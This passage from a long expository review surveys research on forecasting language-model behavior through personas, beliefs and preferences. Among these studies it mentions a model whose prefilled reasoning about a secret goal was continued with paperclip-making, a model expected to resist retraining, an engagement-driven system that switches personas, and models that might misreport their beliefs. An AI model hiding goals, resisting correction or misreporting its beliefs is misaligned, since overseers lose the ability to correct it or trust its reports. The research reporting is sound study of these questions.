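Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior from a narrow training task to unrelated conversations, as a shift in the odds between personas. Suppose there are only two candidate personas, one helpful and one malicious, and the training reply is a page of Moray's threats. If the user asked for a villain's monologue, both personas would be about equally likely to write the page, so training on it would leave the odds between them unchanged. If the user asked for a cake recipe, the helpful persona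 might reply with threats once in 10,000 times and the malicious one once in 100, so the same page would raise the odds of the malicious persona a hundredfold.

Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the context narrows the range further. To forecast a reply, one asks what the Assistant would do. For example, if Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, Marks and colleagues expect it also to prefer not to be retrained to comply with them. The theory also explains, after the fact, some odd behavior that nobody seems to have trained. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. According to the theory, the network was drawing on the human characters in its training text.

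Researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to name making paperclips as the goal. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. The goal belongs to a character that the opening words elicited. A forecaster who attributed it to the model would wrongly expect the model to favor making paperclips in other conversations.

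The theory is less helpful with mistakes that no human character would make. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, began its answer by calling it incorrect, and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray an Assistant that is knowledgeable but also says no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. This may be right, but if the network can portray its character badly, the explanation could fit almost any answer. The statistical observation that the model tends to answer "No" to such questions would have predicted this reply better than attributing any beliefs to the Assistant.

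### Could something other than the persona drive behavior?

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI assistant's behavior the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, they place the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien, tentacled creature, in which the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, they place the view that the network is like an operating system, with no goals, and that all goal-directed behavior comes from the characters it runs.

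An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between personas. *The persona selection model* gives the example of a model trained to keep users engaged. The network might learn to keep several personas available, estimate how bored the user is, and switch personas when the estimate gets high. The system would then act as though it wanted the user's attention, even if none of its personas did. Finally, the network might be continuing a story about the Assistant whose plot the Assistant knows nothing about.

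These possibilities lead to different forecasts for the novelist. If the Assistant accounts for all the behavior, Moray disappears when the novelist ends the scene. If a mechanism switches between characters, a livelier villain may replace Moray whenever the novelist's messages become short. If the network is telling a story about an AI slowly corrupted by playing a villain, some of Moray's malice may appear in the proofreading afterwards.

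When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a code file. They count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because the model showed no sign of coherent goals outside a dialogue. A second result is harder to reconcile with this conclusion. They wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem if a coin landed heads, and the task of planning to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. They then let the model complete the user's sentence about how the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the model tended to favor the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave both outcomes about equal odds.

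A forecaster who attributed the preference only to the Assistant, and expected it to affect only the Assistant's lines, would have predicted an even split. Marks and colleagues think several of the views can explain the result. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other text. They don't think the evidence settles the matter. They had not noticed their theory becoming less predictive during 2025, when companies substantially expanded post-training, but they consider it plausible that it will become less predictive in the future.

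### Candidates for the subject

Philosophers have drawn finer distinctions when asking which entity in a chat service, if any, has a mind. Chalmers (2025) considered models, hardware, virtual instances and threads, and Beckmann and Butlin added two persona-based candidates. A forecaster can compare these candidates without deciding whether any of them has a mind.

| Candidate | What it is | How predictable it is |
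|---|---|---|
| Model | The network and weights behind every conversation | Varies widely with context, so only broad tendencies carry over |
| Physical instance | One piece of hardware running the model | Works on pieces of many unrelated conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model running on one conversation, on whatever hardware | Usually coherent, but a prompt can change its character |
| Thread | A series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last | As above, and may also change when the service switches models |
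| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active | More coherent, but may last only part of a conversation |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in one model that produce a given persona in any conversation | Coherent across conversations, if the persona really recurs |

Chalmers favors the thread, because services sometimes switch models mid-conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* retells his analogy with online shopping, in which Amazon runs a shopper's cart on machines around the world, just as an AI company runs a conversation. One might add that the shopper can predict what will be in the cart at checkout without knowing anything about those machines.

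### Birch's objection and the reply from attention

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that there is any lasting interlocutor. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes a passage in which he points out that data centers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might process three successive steps of a chat. Birch argues that the only continuity between the steps is the text of the conversation so far. He thinks this is far too little to connect them into one persisting subject, so the companion that users seem to meet is an illusion.

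Moray's replies could be perfectly predictable even if Birch is right. The objection affects prediction only if something besides the text passes from one step to the next and influences the reply.

Beckmann and Butlin argue that something carries over from one token to the next through attention, the mechanism by which a network uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. For each token, each attention layer computes and stores keys, which work like index entries, and values, which hold the content. At a later token, the layer computes queries, compares them with the stored keys, and draws in the values from the positions that match best. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 of these links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers.

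Some of the information these links carry resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

The reply is more useful for answering Birch than for forecasting. A model computes its keys and values from the text, so anyone with the text and the weights could recompute them. When a conversation moves to another server, that server usually does this by running the whole transcript through the same model, and it gets almost identical keys and values. Moving Moray from Virginia to Texas should therefore hardly change what he is likely to say next.

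Switching to another model might, however. The new model receives the transcript but not the old keys and values, which would be meaningless to it. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a switch after the words "His hunger" in the second line of the rhyme. The new model could plan a different ending, such as "grew into a lifelong habit". They conclude that such a conversation contains successive minds, and therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread. After a switch, a forecaster can still expect Moray to stick to the alibi he has given the detective, but a twist that the first model had been planning and had not yet written may never appear.

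In a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious, Beckmann and Butlin also adjusted the keys and values stored for the model's earlier replies, without changing the text. They then asked it ten times who it was. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the adjustment and a "language model" with it. The experiment is small and preliminary, but it suggests that a persona lasts through a conversation partly because the network uses its own earlier states.

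### The character and its player

A virtual instance can change character partway through a conversation, which makes its desires a poor guide to what comes next. On the instance-persona view, each change starts a new subject. The drawback is that the new subject remembers everything its predecessor said. On the model-persona view, every appearance of a persona in one model is the same subject, so a forecaster could use what the persona did in one conversation to predict what it will do in another. But two users may tell the same persona contradictory things at the same moment, so the forecaster can carry over only its values and traits and must work out its beliefs separately for each conversation.

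This approach works only if personas recur as recognizable types with boundaries between them. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for this partial. It is strongest for the Assistant, and there is some for a generally malicious persona that appears after certain kinds of fine-tuning. Other characters may be just roles that a persona plays, and Moray is probably one of these.

Keeling and Street offer a way to decide whether to attribute beliefs and desires to a role or to its player. They imagine two people, Roberta and Callum, playing a ruthless queen and a bard in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Attributing beliefs and desires to the two players is enough to predict the game. One could attribute them to the two characters as well, but this is unnecessary, because Roberta's moves can be predicted from what she believes about the queen and her desire to keep the game going. The account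 with only the players also covers moments when somebody breaks character.

They argue that the Assistant, unlike the queen, has no player behind it. The network shows no coherent psychology outside dialogues, as the poem about cats suggests, so the character is the best subject for the attributions. They add that two people independently forecasting the character's behavior would correct their views in the same direction, because its replies would reveal their mistakes. This is plausible, but they don't compare these forecasts with those from a statistical description.

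By the same reasoning, Moray is in the queen's position, and the Assistant is his player. "The Assistant is playing Moray for a novelist" predicts that Moray will lie, that the scene will end on request, and that the Assistant will probably refuse if the detective demands a working recipe for the poison. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, but a model in which researchers have deeply induced the character does not. If researchers deeply induced Moray, the forecaster would do better to attribute the desires to Moray himself.

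The Assistant can also help predict a model speaking as someone else. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. He then asked the model, in each character, whether it had written a given summary. As the pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30.

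For the characters least like the Assistant, the best predictor of these claims was how uncertain the model was about the text when reading it in character, compared with when reading it as the Assistant. When G. tried each of the 22 characters in the Assistant's place, the Assistant still ranked among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. A rule that used this comparison for distinctive characters, and only the character's own uncertainty for the others, predicted the claims of characters left out of the fitting with an average correlation of 0.47. A forecaster who treated the pirate as independent of the Assistant would therefore have missed the most useful comparison. The experiment covers only one model and concerns authorship, not desires.

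## Experiments on belief: predicting one answer from others

Suppose an assistant reads the file of a 70-year-old man with no diabetes and no high blood pressure, and puts the chance that he has chronic kidney disease at 30%. A forecaster who treats the 30% as the assistant's belief can predict its other answers. The assistant should recommend a screening test if the hospital wants to screen everyone with a risk of at least 20%, and it should turn down a bet on the disease that is worth taking only if the chance is above one third. If the assistant's answers to such questions are unrelated, attributing a belief to it only redescribes the first answer.

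Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested predictions of this kind on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain, the model is given a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has kidney disease. In another, it is given part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to vote them out. The unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it is given the materials of a social-science survey experiment, and the unknown is whether the average answer was higher in Condition A than in Condition B.

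Each model gave 16 outputs per case. Three were reports of how likely the unknown was: a number between 0 and 1, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening, and the other twelve added a probability threshold, a bet or a statement of how bad each kind of error would be. Every prompt presented the case from the beginning, so a model could not be consistent just by sticking to an earlier answer in its context, as ChatGPT could when Frankish asked it about Balzac's wedding.

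### What makes the number a belief

Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, called *z*, lies behind all 16 outputs for a case. This assumption alone rules out no combination of outputs, because *z* could work as a lookup table, with all 16 outputs encoded in its digits.

They therefore restrict how *z* can affect the answers. For every decision, a higher *z* must make the model more likely to act, where acting means screening the patient, voting the player out or choosing Condition A. The probability the model states must equal *z* on average, so a *z* of 0.30 stands for a belief of 30%. And *z* must account for everything the answers to one case have in common, because the method treats any remaining variation as independent noise. For each decision, the method fits only two numbers, which determine the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not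 and how sharply its behavior changes around that point.

These restrictions come from decision theory. An agent that wants to screen sick patients and not healthy ones should become more willing to screen as the probability of disease rises. Wilder argues in a blog post that some standard of rationality like this is unavoidable, and that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs.

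Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases for testing and used the rest to fit the method. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, inferring *z* from the decisions alone and predicting the reports.

### Strong and weak models

For the most capable models, the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95. This index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Smolin and Wilder also found an *R*² between 60% and 90%. *R*² is the share of the variation in an output that the predictions account for, compared with always guessing that output's average.

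Weaker models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed general capability. The weaker models' chance of acting still rose with *z*, but only slightly and with a lot of noise. The strongest models came close to switching from one action to the other at a fixed belief. The weaker models' scores may even be too high, because Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which a model failed to give all 16 answers in a readable format. Only 63% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases remained, and in practice a forecaster would have to predict its behavior in the others too.

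Most forecasters would rather ask for a belief than infer it from a dozen other answers. This works well with the best models, whose stated probability alone gives over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Smolin and Wilder measure performance as concordance above chance. If all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, for example, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. For weak models, the stated probability is a considerably worse summary of the belief, and the belief itself is less useful.

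### One decision in three wordings

In these tests, the forecaster had already seen the model make the same kind of decision in other cases. A belief should also help with unfamiliar decisions. To test this, Smolin and Wilder used one rule for every decision that has a threshold:

logit Pr(act) = *α* + *β*[logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

Here *τ* is the threshold that the instruction implies, *α* is the model's general tendency to act, and *β* is how sharply the model responds to the gap between belief and threshold. The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Under this rule, when *α* is 0, the odds of acting equal the ratio of the odds of *z* to the odds of *τ*, raised to the power *β*.

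For the patient with a 30% risk and a model with *β* = 3, the odds of *z* are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. At a threshold of 20%, the odds of *τ* are 0.25, so the ratio of the two odds is 1.71. Its cube is about 5, which makes the chance of screening 0.83. At a threshold of one third, the ratio is 0.86 and its cube is 0.63, so the chance falls to 0.39.

The hospital could also have expressed the threshold as a bet. If the assistant wins 4 points when the patient is sick and loses 1 point when he is healthy, a belief of 30% gives the bet an expected value of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points, so it should accept. If it would win only 2 points, the expected value is −0.1 and it should decline. In general, a bet that wins *r* points and loses 1 is worth taking when *z* is above 1/(*r* + 1). The same threshold applies if missing a sick patient costs *r* times as much as screening a healthy one. Smolin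 and Wilder used four matched sets of prompts, for which the rule gives these chances of acting at a belief of 30%:

| Threshold | Equivalent bet | Cost of a missed case, relative to a needless test | *β* = 1 | *β* = 3 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Win 19, lose 1 | 19 times | 0.89 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 10% | Win 9, lose 1 | 9 times | 0.79 | 0.98 | >0.99 |
| 20% | Win 4, lose 1 | 4 times | 0.63 | 0.83 | >0.99 |
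| 33.3% | Win 2, lose 1 | Twice | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Smolin and Wilder fitted *α* and *β* on two of the three wordings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the three domains, then changed both wording and domain. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the decisions almost perfectly, with an *R*² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Results were similar when they inferred *z* from the reports alone, except that *R*² was lower when Werewolf was the new domain. For weaker models, predictions were much less accurate than when the forecaster had seen examples of the same kind of decision.

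Weaker models show framing effects, so their choices depend on the wording even when the options are equivalent. For three of the models, Smolin and Wilder estimated the degree of belief at which the model became as likely to act as not. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, this point was close to the instructed threshold in all three wordings. For Qwen3 32B and especially Gemma 3 4B, it was further off and varied with the wording. Models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening.

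Suppose a model with *β* = 3 accepts the 4-to-1 bet half the time when its belief is 40%, rather than 20%. At a belief of 30%, it would accept the bet with probability 0.21 but follow the equivalent instruction to screen with probability 0.83. A forecaster who relied on the payoffs alone would get most of the bets wrong. One who had seen the model bet before could correct for its reluctance and keep using the same belief. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such reluctance is irrational, since it could reflect risk aversion. But a forecaster who explains the reluctance by risk aversion should expect the model to avoid risk in other bets too.

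### Predicting an instance from its own reasoning

Sampling makes a model's reasoning differ from run to run. To test whether these differences change what a model believes, Smolin and Wilder gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had each model reason about the unknown five times without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times with a request for a probability, which produced 750 answers per model in each domain.

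Typically, about half of the variance in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before the answer. If a model's answers about one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a forecaster who knows the average answer that follows the reasoning in a given conversation can reduce the uncertainty to about 7 points.

In a further test, Smolin and Wilder collected all 16 outputs after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. They predicted some outputs from others, using evidence either from the same piece of reasoning or from a different one about the same case. Evidence from the same reasoning generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better. Evidence from different reasoning was usually still useful, presumably because a model's runs largely agree on which patients look sick even when they give different risk estimates.

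If a hospital wants to know what the assistant usually recommends, it can sample several runs and average them. To predict what the assistant will do in an ongoing conversation, it should use the reasoning in that conversation. It could also ask the assistant for a probability, but the question and answer would join the context and might affect what follows. It is safer to ask in a copy of the conversation, much as Smolin and Wilder did. Long conversations may need to be checked again, since Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that a model's beliefs can shift unnoticed as text builds up.

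### What decisions reveal that stated beliefs omit

An assistant might estimate the same 30% risk of heart disease for two patients but diagnose only one. If it chooses between them at random, the stated belief leaves nothing out. But if the patients it diagnoses have the disease more often than others with the same stated risk, it must be using information that the 30% estimate omits.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for such omissions in four diagnostic tasks on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning. Each model stated a probability in one conversation and made a decision in another, where it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

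In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities did not. To measure how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained a random forest, a flexible statistical method, to predict the diagnosis from the stated probability, with and without the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% or 6% for each other model, though the average reductions for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check on *z* inferred from all 16 outputs and found that, for highly capable models, the information missing from *z* was below 5% in relative terms.

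Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's decisions move in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with a consistent trend but did not clearly show one, and Llama's decisions about fever were inconsistent with one.

Neither test requires the researcher to know the model's desires. Yamin and colleagues assume only that these desires concern the action and the diagnosis, not the other details in the patient's file. This rules out explaining the model's answers with a different utility function for each patient. A model that passes both tests behaves like some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief, but a model that deliberately misreports its beliefs could also pass.

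These results mean that a model's stated probability is a good but incomplete guide to its decisions, at least for the stronger models. For a model like Llama 4 Scout, it would be worth also collecting some of its earlier decisions.

### Confidence, bets and penalties

Seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much worse in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured each model's confidence about future events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and then asked it to bet on those events at the market's odds. A model that considers an event 70% likely should bet on it if the market probability is 50%, and against it if the market probability is 80%. No model chose the side its own confidence favored in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models often chose the other side in most of theirs.

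The better models could do the arithmetic, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly in a warm-up with a fair coin. But a test with a fair coin can't detect the mistake of backing the likelier outcome whatever the price. A model makes this mistake if it bets on an event it considers 70% likely when the market price implies 80%, and a forecaster who knew the model's estimate could easily predict that bet. Pal and colleagues did not distinguish this mistake from bets unrelated to the model's confidence. They did find that a model tended to choose the same side whether it was told to maximize its winnings or the logarithm of its winnings, with a correlation of around 0.9. Its bets were therefore much easier to predict from its other bets than from its stated confidence.

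This helps explain why Smolin and Wilder found much more consistency. They fitted each model's tipping point to its past decisions, whereas Pal and colleagues compared bets with the best possible ones. Smolin and Wilder's bets also had fixed payoffs with no market price to interpret, and their strongest models were newer.

Pal and colleagues also told models that they could use a search tool if they were unsure of an answer. Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and some combinations of model and measure showed none. When a user says that an answer is wrong, a consistent model should give it up more readily if its confidence was low. GPT-4o did this fairly well, but the Gemini models did no better than much smaller ones.

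A model's calibration hardly helped to predict how consistent its actions were with its confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Across the experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17. Pal and colleagues think the problem may lie partly in how they measured confidence and partly in the models, which may have no fixed internal confidence that guides all their actions.

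Even a good measure of a model's confidence doesn't help predict its decisions if they don't depend on the payoffs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model gained 1 point for a right answer, lost *λ* points for a wrong one, and got nothing for abstaining. It should therefore have answered only when its confidence was at least *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. Instead, the models kept answering nearly every question. On HLE, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% at penalties of 10 or more. Only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain were the ones its confidence called for.

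A forecaster who predicted that GPT-5-mini would answer every question would have done far better. Wang and colleagues told models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain, but this changed almost nothing. They suspect that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer. The contrast with Smolin and Wilder's thresholds suggests that payoffs stated in a prompt may guide a model's advice about a patient without overriding its tendency to answer questions.

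In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. The reports reflected a model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer was correct. This suggests that reported confidence can be more useful for predicting what a model will do with an answer than for deciding whether to trust the answer.

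### Beliefs that break the rules of probability

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of heart disease at 30%. It also estimates that there is an even chance that he smokes, and that his risk is 50% if he does and 20% if he doesn't. Those last three figures imply an overall risk of 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%, so its estimates are inconsistent.

Yamin and colleagues checked for this kind of contradiction and found that the models made substantially larger errors than a statistical method trained on the real probabilities. Models that did well on their decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. Zhu and Griffiths had already found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) that models often break the rules of probability, in systematic ways that resemble human errors. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), stronger models are now mostly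 coherent within a single dialogue but still frequently contradict themselves across separate conversations.

A belief can predict behavior even if it breaks these rules. To predict whether the assistant will screen its 70-year-old patient, a forecaster needs only the 30% figure and some knowledge of how the assistant's decisions change with it. The assistant might also put the chance that the man is healthy at 80%, so that the two figures add up to 110%, but the prediction will still be right as long as the assistant reliably screens whenever the first figure exceeds the threshold. Such contradictions can lead to wrong predictions when the forecaster has to combine several beliefs, for example by using the figures for smokers and nonsmokers to predict what the assistant will say about a patient whose smoking status is unknown.

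A model's updated belief can also be inconsistent with its earlier answers and yet more accurate than a consistent one. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence should multiply the odds of a hypothesis by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and rates a test result as three times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones. After seeing that result, it should move to odds of 3 to 4, or 43%, so an answer of 35% would be inconsistent. But if the result is really only twice as likely in sick patients, the correct figure is 33%, and 35% is closer to it than 43% is.

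In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having models take in evidence. They measured how far each update departed from Bayes' theorem, which they call the information processing gap. With some methods, the models' updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task than an exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is itself inaccurate.

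This matters for Dennett's advice to work out what a system ought to believe. In the example of the test result, a forecaster who applied Bayes' theorem to the model's stated figures would predict 43%, while one who ignored those figures and asked what the evidence supports would predict 33%, which is much closer to the model's actual answer. The theorem may become a better guide as models improve, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable base models follow it more closely.

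### A missing comparison, and longer tasks

Smolin and Wilder compared their method with two more flexible versions. One gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and the other let the chance of acting rise with *z* along a more flexible curve. Neither predicted noticeably better, but both still required the chance of acting to rise with the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder did not test a statistical predictor that could learn any pattern linking a model's other answers, or the patient's file, to the decision, such as a random forest. Yamin and colleagues used random forests, but to predict patients' diagnoses rather than the models' decisions.

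Such a predictor might do well within one domain. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each with four qualities rated low, medium or high. A simple formula that gave each quality a fixed weight correctly predicted 80.4% of choices in new pairs. The models' own reports were a poorer guide to what drove their choices, since the quality they named as most important matched the formula's only 61% of the time.

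A forecaster could write a similar formula for kidney screening, based on details such as the patient's age and blood pressure, without mentioning beliefs. That formula would be useless for Werewolf, whereas Smolin and Wilder's rule predicted well there after training on the other two domains. This transfer is their best evidence that attributing beliefs does more than summarize past answers. Still, an unconstrained predictor given the stated probability and the threshold might transfer just as well.

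Each of Smolin and Wilder's problems involves one decision about one yes-or-no question, which they acknowledge is a very limited part of what people use language models for. Even in Werewolf, the model only comments on a transcript and never plays the next round. Behavior in longer tasks appears to be harder to predict from beliefs. In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns. Larger models were better at working out the hidden facts behind the evidence, but did not reliably use them to predict outcomes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that early in a game, models can update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, but they get worse at it as the game goes on.

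Predicting a choice among more than two answers would also require more than one number. To predict which of seven players a model will vote out, a forecaster has to compare seven beliefs, and a framing effect that raised just one of them could change the predicted vote.

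## Experiments on preference: orderly choices that change with the task

To predict what a model will do, a forecaster needs to know its preferences as well as its beliefs. Researchers usually estimate preferences by having the model choose between pairs of outcomes many times and fitting a score to each outcome. Recent models choose consistently enough that these scores predict choices left out of the fitting. But the scores change when the same choices come up during a different task, such as writing a news article or a video script.

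### From choices to scores

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether it would rather receive a kayak or a pet parrot, and it picks the kayak 76 times. A ranking records only that the kayak comes first. A Thurstonian utility model, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, also records how reliably it does. It gives each outcome *i* an average utility *μ_i* and a spread *σ_i*. It then treats every choice as two random draws, one from each outcome's bell curve, and the higher draw wins. The probability that the model chooses *i* over *j* is

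Pr(*i* over *j*) = Φ((*μ_i* − *μ_j*) / √(*σ_i*² + *σ_j*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

If the kayak has a utility of 1, the parrot a utility of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is 0.76. If the model also picks the parrot over a horse 76% of the time, and the horse has the same spread, the horse's utility must be −1. The model should then pick the kayak over the horse 92% of the time, although the researcher has never asked about that pair.

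The formula uses only differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every average leaves all the predictions unchanged. Calling one outcome "twice as good" as another is therefore meaningless without a chosen zero point.

### Coherence in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted such scores to 23 models, using 500 outcomes that ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and averaged the results. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, they tested only a selection, favoring outcomes with similar scores or few comparisons so far. They then checked the fitted scores against pairs they had left out of the fitting.

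The scores predicted these held-out choices better as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers the kayak to the parrot, the parrot to the horse, and the horse to the kayak, also became rarer. For the largest models, they made up less than 1% of the sampled triples, whereas choosing by coin flip would produce them in 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, so that a 50% chance of $100 had a utility about halfway between those of $100 and nothing.

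A utility model summarizes a very large number of possible choices with only two numbers per outcome, or 1,000 for the whole set. That makes it a serious candidate for a description of the language model's desires. But some of the comparisons are easy, since anyone could guess that an assistant will prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike. A high score on a mixture of easy and hard pairs doesn't show how well the method predicts the hard ones.

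Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which they suggest is due to overlapping training data. A forecaster might then predict one model's choices by asking another model, without attributing desires to either. Comparing the accuracy of this method with that of the fitted scores would be useful.

The most widely discussed results concern exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

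*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *N* is the quantity. If two goods have the same slope *a*, one unit of the first is worth *e*^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*) units of the second. By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it might deny any such preference if someone asked it outright.

These exchange rates depend exponentially on the utility gap, so small changes in utility can change them a lot. With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one, and reducing the gap to 0.8 halves the rate to five to one. If both outcomes have a spread of 1, a gap of 1.15 means only that the model picks one life over the other about 79% of the time. The choice probabilities are therefore a safer basis for forecasting than the exchange rate.

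### Wording, format and answer order

Researchers had good reason to ask whether such scores depended on wording. Early studies gave models questionnaires designed for people, including political compass tests, opinion surveys and personality inventories, and found consistent patterns. But as Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the results changed when later researchers varied the language, question order or permitted answers. Researchers asked models to choose between two options partly in response to this problem.

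Models were similarly unstable on tests with right answers. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues (2023) in which changing only the formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Cao and colleagues (2024) found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, and no sign that larger Llama 2 models were steadier than smaller ones.

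More recent small models are still sensitive to wording. Sadrieh tested four models from two families and found that, on average, 54% of the variation in a model's score on an individual example came from the interaction between the wording and the example, so a phrasing that helped with one question could hurt with another. A forecaster could correct for a model's general reluctance to bet in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, but can't make a single correction for each phrasing here. Sadrieh nearly halved the variation in fully fine-tuned models by resolving conflicts during training between the weight changes that different phrasings would produce.

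Preferences between widely different outcomes seem to be more stable. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors and altered capitalization, with labels other than A and B, and with different wording. They also placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated software engineering text. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. This is good evidence that the preferences hold up under incidental changes, at least in these two models. But the engineering text had no bearing on the choice, and a task that gives the model a reason to choose differently is a harder test.

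Answer order affected some choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They interpret always picking "A" as GPT-4o's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose, and averaging the two orders did make the utility model considerably more accurate on held-out pairs.

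The averaged utility model predicts a 50% chance of choosing the car over $3,000. This is the right forecast for someone who doesn't know the order of the options. But a forecaster who can see the prompt should predict "A" with near certainty, and to do that they need a statistical rule about positions as well as the utilities.

### Testing the axioms of choice

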